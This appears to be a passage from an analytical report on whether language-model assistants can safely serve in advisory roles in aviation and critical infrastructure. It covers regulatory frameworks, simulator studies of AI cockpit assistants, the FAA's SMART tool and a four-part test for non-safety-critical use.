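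For systems whose failures are minor, the limit is 1 in 1,000. At one question an hour, it would take 3,000 correct answers to support a claim that an assistant meets this limit, which is a manageable test. But an assistant that gets 1% of its answers wrong would make about 30 errors in that test. It could meet the limit only if most of its wrong answers had no effect on safety, or if people reliably caught nearly all of them. Because these assistants have error rates of a few per cent and users miss some of the errors, they fit best in the "no safety effect" class.

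The same software can belong in different classes depending on its use. Darrell and colleagues had language models review radio calls and weather reports from an airport without a control tower and decide whether the situation was dangerous. On 94 invented scenarios, the models typically scored above 0.85 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed dangers and false alarms. If such a tool is used after the flights have landed and misses a dangerous approach, the safety team is roughly where it would have been without the tool. The researchers also suggest that its output could go to pilots as advice. A pilot on final approach who hears nothing from it might then assume that the runway is clear.

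## Rules that limit language models to advisory work

Regulators and security agencies have begun to specify where organisations may use language models, but much of what they have published isn't binding. The EU's AI Act is law, but Europe's detailed aviation rules on AI are still proposals, and a blunt official warning against using language models for safety decisions appears in voluntary guidance.

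### Guidance for power plants and other infrastructure

Nine security agencies in seven countries issued the warning to organisations that run critical infrastructure. It appears in the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA's) *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that control physical equipment, such as a dam or a wastewater plant.

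The agencies divide a site into layers using the Purdue Model, an established scheme. Level 0 contains sensors and valves, level 1 the controllers that regulate a process, level 2 the screens from which operators supervise it, and level 3 site-wide systems such as stores of sensor histories. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, "potentially on data exported from the OT network".

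This describes common practice and does not prohibit anything. In a power plant, for example, a planner in the office might ask the assistant how often a pump overheated last year. The assistant would answer from a copy of the temperature records and have no connection to the pump.

Later, in a table of risks, the agencies advise that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". By "safety" they mean only physical safety. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own and that it can hallucinate, which gives operators false information to decide with. They list unsafe operating conditions, equipment damage and halted production as possible results.

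The restriction covers making decisions, but the concern about false information behind it applies equally to giving advice. A plant could comply with the wording and still let a language model advise the person who makes a safety decision. Whether that causes harm would depend on how well the plant follows the rest of the guidance, which covers oversight.

CISA says that people remain responsible for physical safety and that the right oversight depends on what the AI can do. If the AI only makes recommendations, staff can review them through the plant's existing process for approving changes. If it acts on equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice, so the agencies advise limiting such control unless a person is involved. They also recommend sending data out of the control network without giving the AI a lasting connection back into it, logging the AI's inputs and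 outputs, and setting thresholds for returning to systems without AI.

Some of this advice suits sensor readings better than questions about records. The agencies suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as a second sensor or their own senses. An operator can touch a pump to check whether it is hot now, but can't use the same method to check an answer about how often it overheated last year.

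The guidance also describes a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk listed in the example is replacing equipment too early. Missing a failure seems worse, and staff are less likely to notice that error.

### EASA's levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its levels on how much control a person keeps. It set them out in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The examples in the table are invented.

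| Level | What the AI does | Example in traffic management |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorts delay notices by cause overnight |
| 1, assistance | Helps a person find information, analyse it or decide | Summarises past wind programs at Newark |
| 2, teaming | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Extends a program, which the manager can reverse |
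| 3, advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Runs programs and alerts a manager only to certain problems |

Each of the upper three levels has two parts, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on EASA's latest concept paper. At level 1A the AI improves what a person perceives, and at 1B it helps the person choose, but the person makes the decision in both cases. An assistant that summarises past programs would be at 1A, and one that recommends when to end today's program would be at 1B.

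A controller's assistant that only gave advice would also be at Level 1, although its errors could do far more harm than those of a planner's assistant. EASA therefore uses a second scale, an assurance level that rises with the harm a failure could cause, much like the severity classes for aircraft equipment. It expects more evidence for more critical functions. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes one version of this scale for aircraft and flight operations and another for air traffic services.

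EASA also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It wants that person to have a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to override the system. The warning fits the flight experiments, in which people followed a faulty aid even with correct instruments in front of them.

### When a tool needs qualification

According to EASA's paper, an AI tool used by an approved organisation, such as an airline or a maintenance company, may not need qualification (formal evidence that it is fit for its job) if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. This test is the paper's most useful idea for an assistant that answers questions about records.

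An assistant may not need qualification if its user checks the answer against the source, as when a mechanic asks how tightly to fasten a bolt and then reads the figure in the maintenance manual at the linked page. But if a safety analyst closes an inquiry because the assistant found no reports of a false terrain warning, the assistant should have qualification, because nobody has verified its answer.

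A checker who catches 60% of wrong answers has not "fully" verified the answers, and neither has someone who opens one notice to confirm a maximum. Under a strict reading, many assistants that count or rank safety records would therefore need qualification, even if a person reads every answer. Asking whether the output is fully verified is a better test than asking whether the tool is "advisory", because it depends on what people do with the output. However, EASA presents this test as a principle for the framework to follow, not as a rule already in force.

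### The European proposals

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, they set general standards for systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2). The standards cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The proposal also leaves room for controlled experiments with AI in lower-risk areas, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

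The public comment period closed in March 2026. As of 10 September, EASA had not yet published its responses or a revised text. It had also not published a second proposal, planned for 2026, which will adapt the general standards to particular parts of aviation. The second proposal will probably matter more than the first for most airlines and air traffic services.

EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, lists 17 sets of rules to amend, including those for maintenance, flight operations, air traffic services and ground handling. An assistant for maintenance logs could therefore come under different detailed rules from one for delay notices, even if both use the same model.

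It is less clear how the first proposal would treat a language model. The terms of reference build on an earlier concept paper about machine learning, and AIN describes the proposal as covering data-driven AI. Language models learn from data, so the proposal would presumably cover them. But in the slides *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, gives language models as an example of "hybrid AI", EASA's term for techniques that combine approaches, such as machine learning and reasoning from an explicit store of knowledge. If the final rules treat data-driven and hybrid AI separately, a builder will need to know which category applies.

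EASA's next concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, deals with language models more directly. EASA (2026) released the draft in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3 systems and more AI techniques. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, it explicitly includes language models and cautiously allows ready-made ones. Developers would have to evaluate the model's performance carefully and observe strict limits on how critical its function can be. EASA doesn't present the paper as definitive guidance, and it isn't law.

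The essay also describes a proposal that would let EASA lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This partly addresses the objection that strict rules might exclude an assistant that makes fewer mistakes than people do. Developers could also run a system in "shadow operations", alongside the real operation, to collect data. For a records assistant, that could mean giving it managers' real questions for several months without showing them the answers.

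EASA is also studying specific uses. At its 2025 AI conference, Lufthansa Group presented a language-model assistant for troubleshooting, which it was investigating with the agency under an Innovation Partnership Contract (EASA, 2025). The ten finalists in a competition at the 2026 conference included a system that analyses aviation safety reports and one that helps crews compare options in the cockpit. According to AVweb, the cockpit system's developer told the audience that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". That seems to put the system at Level 1, but the level alone doesn't show how critical its advice is.

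### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA has worked in the opposite order, approving individual applications first and leaving broader standards for later. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare the two agencies from manufacturers' viewpoint in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They explain that the FAA expects to revise the strategy in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, and that it prefers existing approval methods unless they are clearly inadequate.

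One of the roadmap's principles is to start with narrow, less critical functions, such as advisory functions at level D, and expand as confidence grows. Level D covers software whose failure would have only minor effects. Bezzecchi and colleagues give the example of a tool from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins gave the FAA details of the network's design, training data, operating conditions and test results, and the two agreed on what evidence would show that the tool met the rules.

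This is a useful precedent for advisory AI, but it applies only partly to language models. The altitude tool has a narrow set of inputs and outputs, and engineers can presumably compare its recommendations with those of the slower algorithm. A traffic manager can type anything into a language-model assistant, and there is no reference algorithm for checking its summary of a hundred incident reports.

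The roadmap also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed once in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The first approvals will cover only fixed models. A language model can meet this condition if the airline keeps its own copy. The condition would be much harder to meet if the airline reaches the model over the internet and the provider can replace it, as Google did when it redirected requests from Gemini 3.5 Flash to a newer version.

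EASA's starting limit is a little looser. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote it as saying that, at first, it will accept only applications whose machine-learning parts have no items at levels A or B, the two highest. In principle, this allows level C items, whose failure could have major effects. Neither agency permanently rules out more critical uses, but both require better evidence before allowing them, which is sensible given how quickly the models change.

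### What the FAA told its own staff

The roadmap covers AI in aircraft and other systems that need approval. The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2024) covers the agency's employees and contractors. This interim policy took effect on 3 October 2024 with a cancellation date of 3 October 2025, so its terms show the agency's approach in 2024 but may no longer bind staff.

The notice did not prohibit assistants that search records. One of its examples of a use that FAA offices could request technical help with was a chatbot that can query documents. Staff could use only approved software, had to discuss their use with a manager and could not put non-public information into tools outside secure government systems.

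Its provisions barred staff from citing generative AI as direct evidence or authority for a decision, and required people to review all output for validity, accuracy and completeness. An appendix on hallucination warned that language models "often provide no indication to the user when responses are inaccurate".

A manager could meet both requirements for a single delay figure by opening the original advisory and citing it instead. Reviewing a claim about the longest delay on record for completeness would mean searching every advisory. The FAA's policy applied the same requirement to both answers, but busy staff would probably have met it less often for the claim about the longest delay.

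### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies across industries and entered into force on 1 August 2024. As adopted, it defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. This definition is close to the ordinary meaning of "safety-critical" and depends on what the component does, regardless of the kind of AI it contains.

The EU AI Act applies to aviation mainly through the sector's own rules. EASA explains that Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, so that the EU must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes detailed aviation rules for AI safety components. These requirements include risk management, good data, transparency and human oversight. The Act's article on oversight requires that the people in charge of a high-risk system be able to stay aware of automation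 bias.

An assistant is almost certainly a safety component if a controller uses it to check whether a runway is clear, but probably not if it helps a traffic manager find old delay notices and its errors lead only to delays. In electricity supply, the 2024 text similarly treats AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running the network. A tool that only summarises last year's maintenance costs would fall outside that category.

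The Act's original timetable had most of the high-risk rules start on 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, but the European Commission proposed later dates in November 2025. For safety components in aviation, the more important date is when the EU adopts the rules EASA is still preparing. The Act's obligations for developers of general-purpose models already apply, but they don't determine whether an airline may use such a model in a safety-critical role.

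### Technology, function and human control

The texts differ in what they limit as well as in their legal force.

| Text | Legal force | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, applying in stages | Function: extra requirements for safety components |
| EASA's first proposal | Not yet binding | Function and human control |
| EASA's draft concept paper | Draft guidance | Function and human control, with strict limits for ready-made language models |
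| FAA roadmap | Strategy | Function: less critical uses first |
| FAA staff notice | Internal policy, due to lapse in October 2025 | Technology and human control: review of all generative AI output |
| Nine agencies' guidance | Voluntary | Technology and function: no safety decisions by language models |

A rule that limits language models to advisory work is easy to understand, which helps a plant manager who has to decide quickly. But it treats very different systems alike. A language model that only chooses among approved database queries is much less likely to give a wrong maximum than one that reads four notices and writes an answer.

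Limits on function follow the severity of possible errors more closely, but a general assistant has no fixed function. An airline may install one to compile delay statistics and later find that mechanics are using the same software to ask whether a fault is safe to leave until the next inspection. EASA suggests that regulators ask applicants what a system should not be used for. An operator would also have to enforce those exclusions, for instance by restricting who can use the assistant and which records it can search.

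Human control is the least reliable limit when used alone, because it assumes that the person can catch the error. EASA suggests asking whether the person's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. A traffic manager may have time to check an assistant's count on a quiet morning, but has less time and more reason to rely on the answer during a snowstorm with programs at several airports.

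## When advice affects safety

Even when an assistant only gives advice, its answers can reach a safety-critical decision in several ways, sometimes without anyone having planned it.

### From an answer to an action

One way is automation bias. If staff accept nearly everything an assistant recommends, their approval is a formality. An organisation can estimate how bad this is from its own logs, because

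share of advice that is wrong and accepted ≥ share that is wrong − share that staff reject

Suppose 5% of the recommendations are wrong and staff reject 1%. Even if every rejection is justified, staff accept at least four out of every five wrong recommendations. A low rejection rate is fine when the error rate is just as low, but someone has to check a sample of the recommendations properly to know the error rate.

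Lack of time has the same effect on careful people. A manager who has ten minutes for a three-hour check can use the answer unchecked or ignore it. Either way, the manager doesn't make the informed judgement that an advisory role is supposed to provide.

An answer can also end up in a document that other people rely on. In October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a November match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had advised the group, and the force's material referred to an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, first told members of Parliament that the mistake came from an ordinary web search. In January 2026 he wrote to them that it came from Microsoft Copilot, a language-model assistant.

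The police also relied on accounts of disorder around a 2024 match in Amsterdam, so the group might have imposed the ban without the invented West Ham match. But anyone could have checked the West Ham match against a list of past results in about a minute, and nobody did before the decision. Few people would call background research such as looking up old fixtures safety-critical. By the time the group met, though, the match was part of police advice on public safety, and the group's members had no reason to suspect that a language model had supplied it.

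Skills can fade as well. A manager who used to search the archive 100 times a year, and now does so for one question in 20, practices only five times a year, and new staff may not practice at all. Much of the checking described earlier depended on experience, as when an analyst thought 2,800 flights was too many for one day. Those studies lasted about an hour per person, so they couldn't show whether people lose this sense after a year of relying on an assistant, though it seems likely that some would.

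The assistant's role can also grow. A traffic office might first use an assistant to summarise last winter's delay programs, then paste its summaries into the morning briefing, then ask it when to end today's program. Each change is small, and the assistant remains advisory throughout. Unless someone is responsible for reassessing its use at each step, the original judgement that it was harmless will stay on file after it no longer applies.

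### Two assistants in a flight simulator

Pilots are a good test of the advisory label because they have full authority to ignore an assistant and a strong reason to get the decision right. *A Pilot Study*, by Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, compared two assistants in simulated flights modelled on real accidents. The researchers randomly assigned 23 volunteers, mostly private pilots, to one of the assistants without telling them which one the team had designed.

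One group had Claude 3 Opus, a general-purpose language model from 2024, as an assistant. It could search the aircraft's manuals, instructional videos, and runway and airspace information, and pilots could type or speak their questions. The other group had LISA, which the researchers built from past accident and near-accident reports using fixed rules and machine learning. LISA read the simulated aircraft's instruments and gave short warnings without being asked.

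The pilots had to fly a fully loaded Beechcraft G36, a small single-engine aeroplane, out of Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado. The researchers set the temperature to 39°C, because hot, thin air makes it harder to climb. In the first scenario, the engine lost some power, and the only sign was a reading of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650. Pilots needed to reject the take-off. In the second scenario, the engine worked, but the wind favoured a runway that led into a canyon. Pilots needed to choose the opposite runway, take off with the flaps up and resist the urge to pull the nose up when the aircraft climbed slowly. They had two attempts.

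| Scenario | Succeeded with the general assistant | Succeeded with LISA |
|---|---|---|
| Partial engine failure | 0% | 80% |
| Hot, high take-off | 36% | 100% |

All 11 pilots with the general assistant took off with the failing engine and crashed. Such a large gap between the groups would almost never occur by chance, even with so few people. Both assistants were advisory, so we can't tell from the label "advisory" which of them would help.

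The crashes don't all have the same cause. In the first scenario, a pilot who hadn't noticed the low reading had no reason to ask about it, and an assistant that only answers questions couldn't warn the pilot. This limitation would remain even if the model never gave a wrong answer.

The general assistant hallucinated in the second scenario. By then, nine of the 11 pilots had stopped using it, which Arnold and colleagues attribute to frustration and lost trust. The other two asked it about the flaps. Most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly extended, and the model wrongly applied this to the G36, although the aircraft's handbook was in its document collection. Its answer matched what most of the pilots already believed, and both pilots who received it crashed.

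The assistant's advice reduced the aircraft's performance and probably contributed to the crashes of the two pilots who used it, but two pilots are too few to show how much. Arnold and colleagues write in their summary that the assistant "led directly to two crashes", which is a stronger claim than their results support. Five of the nine pilots who ignored the assistant also crashed. If the advice had made no difference, there would still have been about a 38% chance that both users were among the seven pilots who crashed.

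The comparison has other limits. LISA had live flight data and spoke up unprompted, while the general assistant had no live data and spoke only when prompted, so the study can't separate the effect of using a language model from that of the interface. No group flew without an assistant. The researchers were testing their own system on problems that, as they acknowledge, are trivial for a pilot who has the right information, and they built LISA from the same kind of accident reports that inspired the scenarios. They used a consumer flight simulator, which gives pilots almost none of the physical sensations they rely on in a real aircraft. They also excluded anyone who declined to fly, as a cautious pilot might well do in those conditions.

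A current model would probably find the right flap setting in the handbook, but the pilot would have no practical way to check the answer during the take-off.

### Advice in an emergency

*LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that receives live flight data, which the general assistant in the LISA study lacked. It uses GPT-4o and runs in a flight simulator with an Airbus A320neo.

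LeRAAT starts when the pilot asks a question or when the aircraft raises a serious warning or caution. It collects the flight data, the aircraft's fault messages, and the runways and weather at nearby airports. It then searches the manuals for the ten most relevant passages and sends everything to the model, which writes a short recommendation. The pilot can ask follow-up questions, such as how long the fuel will last.

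In one demonstration, an aircraft flying from Miami to San Francisco has much less fuel in one wing than in the other. LeRAAT identifies a possible leak and ranks the airports where the pilot could land. In another demonstration, two hydraulic pumps fail during an approach to Seattle in bad weather. LeRAAT recommends continuing to land despite weaker brakes and flight controls, since more systems may fail if the aircraft stays in the air.

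Three professional pilots flew these two scenarios and commented on the advice. They liked the ranked list of airports, which one current A320 pilot said other systems lacked. They wanted to speak instead of type, and they wanted more information about runway directions and official notices of temporary changes, such as closures. Without those notices, the assistant could recommend an airport whose long runway is closed.

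Schlichting and colleagues did not measure how often the advice was right. They had no comparison group and did not give any pilot wrong advice to see whether the pilot would catch it. They observed that pilots who followed the instructions resolved the situation faster than those who didn't. They add that this is not necessarily a measure of success, and they are right, because a pilot can also follow wrong advice quickly.

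LeRAAT's main safeguard is that the pilot remains the final authority. The researchers also warn that a hallucination is "difficult to identify without a separate verification mechanism", and a pilot on approach with failing hydraulics has little time to check the advice. LeRAAT is therefore both advisory and safety-critical, like the fuel gauge. The researchers present it as a proof of concept, and it needs the kind of evidence they are now gathering in a larger quantitative study with pilots of small aircraft.

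### SMART

The largest current dispute about advisory AI in aviation concerns the FAA's Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART), a planning tool much closer to the traffic manager's work than to the pilot's. Air Space Intelligence, a software company, is building it under a 12-year, $875 million contract. The FAA launched it around Washington's three main airports on 21 September 2026 and extended it to all 22 US en route centres, which handle traffic between airports, on 10 November.

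The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a tool that uses AI to predict traffic flows from airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and other data. It looks for conflicts before flights depart and recommends routes and departure times. The FAA has not said publicly what type of AI this is. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*, describes it as predictive analytics, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI". Nothing in these descriptions suggests that a language model produces the recommendations. SMART therefore offers no evidence about hallucination and is relevant only to whether calling a tool advisory keeps it from affecting safety.

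The agency has a reasonable case that it does. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington study the output and forward proposals to the national command center in Virginia, which sends them to individual facilities, where managers decide whether to adopt them. A bad recommendation would have to get past all three groups before it affected a flight, and controllers would still be responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

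The FAA also expects benefits, including some for safety. In *FAA's MODERN SKIES (2026)*, which announced the contract, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford argued that solving scheduling conflicts before departure would reduce both delays and controllers' workload. Air Space Intelligence's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, called the technology "commercially proven" and said major airlines already used it. If these claims are right, refusing the tool also carries a risk, because tired controllers with crowded screens are a hazard.

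By 10 November, the FAA had credited SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights over 50 days, or fewer than four a day. The agency put the average saving at 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. The figures don't include how many recommendations managers rejected, or how many made things worse for the flight or surrounding traffic. They suggest that the tool can save fuel, but they are far too limited to support a claim about safety.

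### What lawmakers asked for

More than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to pause SMART in a letter dated 9 October (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They had seen no safety evaluations or test reports, and several sources had told them that frontline staff learned of the launch only days ahead or not at all. One of the signatories, Don Beyer, had said a week earlier that a conversation with Bedford eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*).

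The letter cites research on automation bias, and several of its questions directly concern the advisory label. The lawmakers asked how much weight staff should give a recommendation, and whether they could override one after their local managers had accepted it. They asked whether the FAA records which recommendations people accept and reject, data the agency would need for the calculation at the start of this section. They also asked which AI models SMART uses and how it performs in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage.

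The lawmakers also asked the government to say in writing whether it had classed SMART as "high-impact". A federal memorandum puts AI used in traffic control systems in that category, and requires testing before use, an independently reviewed impact assessment and operator training. If the department regards SMART as only a planning aid, it might conclude that these requirements don't apply.

In October, Democrats on the House transportation committee also asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review how the FAA had assessed the risks, according to *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026).

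The lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national deployment. Counted from the launch, those 90 days would end on 20 December, but the FAA extended the tool from three airports to the whole country on day 50. Its announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. The FAA may have had good reasons to end the trial early, but it hasn't published them.

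Twenty-four House Democrats wrote again on 24 November, requesting answers by 30 November. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) says they asked what data the FAA had used to validate SMART and how air traffic control would cope if the software failed. They also raised reports that the agency may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace. The FAA declined to comment to Reuters and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly. It does not appear to have published a response by early December.

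The FAA may have tested SMART thoroughly, so the missing documents don't show that it is unsafe. But outsiders can't check this without the test results, and calling the system "advisory" doesn't make those results unnecessary.

### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after the expansion, the FAA halted departures nationwide from about 3:54 to 8:15 p.m. US Eastern time. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that more than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began and at least 827 flights had diverted by 7:05. When reporters asked whether the new tool, SMART, was responsible, Duffy replied that it has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems that process radar data for controllers, and could not have affected them.

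Officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in the FAA's old telecommunications network. CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) later cited sources who said that a network update had caused a reboot and a crash. On 1 December, Bedford told a House subcommittee that a contractor had accidentally set off the outage while trying to fix a network problem (Chappell, 2026, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*). None of these accounts involves SMART. The denial comes from the agency that runs the tool, but it is specific and fits the other evidence, and the timing alone is a poor reason to doubt it.

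The lack of a direct connection is a good answer to the reporters' question, because it means a fault in SMART can't freeze a radar display. But bad advice could still cause harm if people accept it. For example, if SMART underestimates the traffic heading for one area and a facility adopts its plan, controllers in that area will have to separate more aircraft than they expected.

The FAA's fact sheet says that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely separated and that "SMART helps them do that." If SMART's recommendations can help with separation, bad ones can make it harder. The effect is indirect and probably small, because controllers can slow the flow or hold aircraft elsewhere.

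Having several people review a proposal also provides less protection than it seems to. Managers at a facility receive the proposal from the command center, not from a computer program, and may reasonably assume that colleagues have checked it. If the specialists in Washington catch 60% of bad proposals and everyone after them trusts their judgment, the whole chain catches 60%.

SMART may also leave people with fewer ways to notice a mistake. The fact sheet lists airlines and the FAA planning from different data as a problem, and offers a single shared picture as the solution. This should prevent a lot of confusion. But a disagreement between an airline's forecast and the FAA's sometimes reveals that one of them is wrong, and using the same forecast removes that check. The tool also updates its recommendations through the day, so some will arrive when planners have much less time than they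 had the night before.

### Four tests of a non-safety-critical role

These cases suggest four questions to ask before calling a particular use of an assistant non-safety-critical. The questions apply to that use, not to the software as a whole.

Whether advice affects safety depends on the worst that could happen if someone acted on an answer that was wrong in the most harmful direction. Average errors are a bad guide, since even most wrong flap settings would be harmless on a long runway at sea level.

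Whether a person can check the assistant's advice depends on how much time they have and how long the check takes. The comparison should use the busiest day on which people will use the assistant. A three-hour check that is possible for a decision a week away is useless for one due in ten minutes.

The assistant's answer can be checked against an independent source, such as the notices themselves or a colleague who worked that day. A second document that someone wrote from the assistant's answer isn't independent, and the invented football match went unnoticed because such a document was counted as a source.

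If the person misses an error in the answer, preventing harm depends on a later safeguard. That safeguard has to work on this kind of error and must not rely on the same answer. For example, a controller who sees two aircraft converging on radar is a safeguard against a bad delay plan. A manager who signs off a summary without opening the records is relying on the summary itself, so the approval does not protect against its errors.

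If the worst result is trivial, the other three tests hardly matter. If it is serious, the role can count as non-safety-critical only when later safeguards reliably prevent the harm. Having time to check an answer and a source to check it against helps people catch errors, but they still miss some. The table applies the tests to three uses.

| Test | Trainee's history question | Same-day delay plan | Cockpit emergency |
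|---|---|---|---|
| Worst result of a believed wrong answer | A mistaken idea of past delays | Too many arrivals, holding and diversions | Loss of the aircraft |
| Time to check | Days | Hours, or minutes in a storm | Seconds to minutes |
| Independent source | The archive | Notices, forecasts and colleagues | Instruments and manuals, if there is time |
| Later safeguards | Instructors and supervised work | Revised plans, controllers and spare fuel | Few |

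Using the assistant for training is clearly not safety-critical, with one reservation. If a trainee asks for the longest delay program in San Francisco's history, a wrong answer such as ChatATC's 784 minutes would at worst embarrass the trainee in an exam. But if the assistant teaches a general rule, such as that wind programs at Newark usually end within three hours, the trainee may still believe it when planning real traffic two years later. Instructors should check such rules before trainees learn them.

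The delay plan is less clear-cut. If a wrong answer about past wind programs leads the manager to end today's program too early, too many flights will arrive. On an ordinary day, the manager has time to open several notices first and can extend the program later, and aircraft carry reserve fuel for holding or diverting. On 13 November, these safeguards handled hundreds of diversions along with faulty radar data and communications, which was far worse than what one badly timed program would cause.

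This use passes as long as those safeguards have spare capacity. They may not during a snowstorm, when several airports are short of capacity, alternates are filling up and controllers already have as many aircraft as they can manage. The manager also has the least time to check then. An organisation could reasonably allow the assistant on normal days and, in severe conditions, limit it to approved queries or single facts with a link to the notice. SMART's recommendations need at least the same care because they reach many facilities at once.

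Language models are unsuitable for advising pilots in a cockpit emergency because a wrong answer could kill everyone on board, the pilot may have no time to check it against the manual, and there is little to stop a wrong decision from taking effect. The experiments with two-person crews suggest that a second pilot may add less protection than hoped.

Failing the tests doesn't have to lead to a ban. Most of the pilots with LISA survived simulated flights in which most or all of the pilots without it died, so a good emergency adviser might save lives. Its developers would have to show how often it is wrong and what pilots do when it is, with the rigour expected of other safety-critical aviation equipment.
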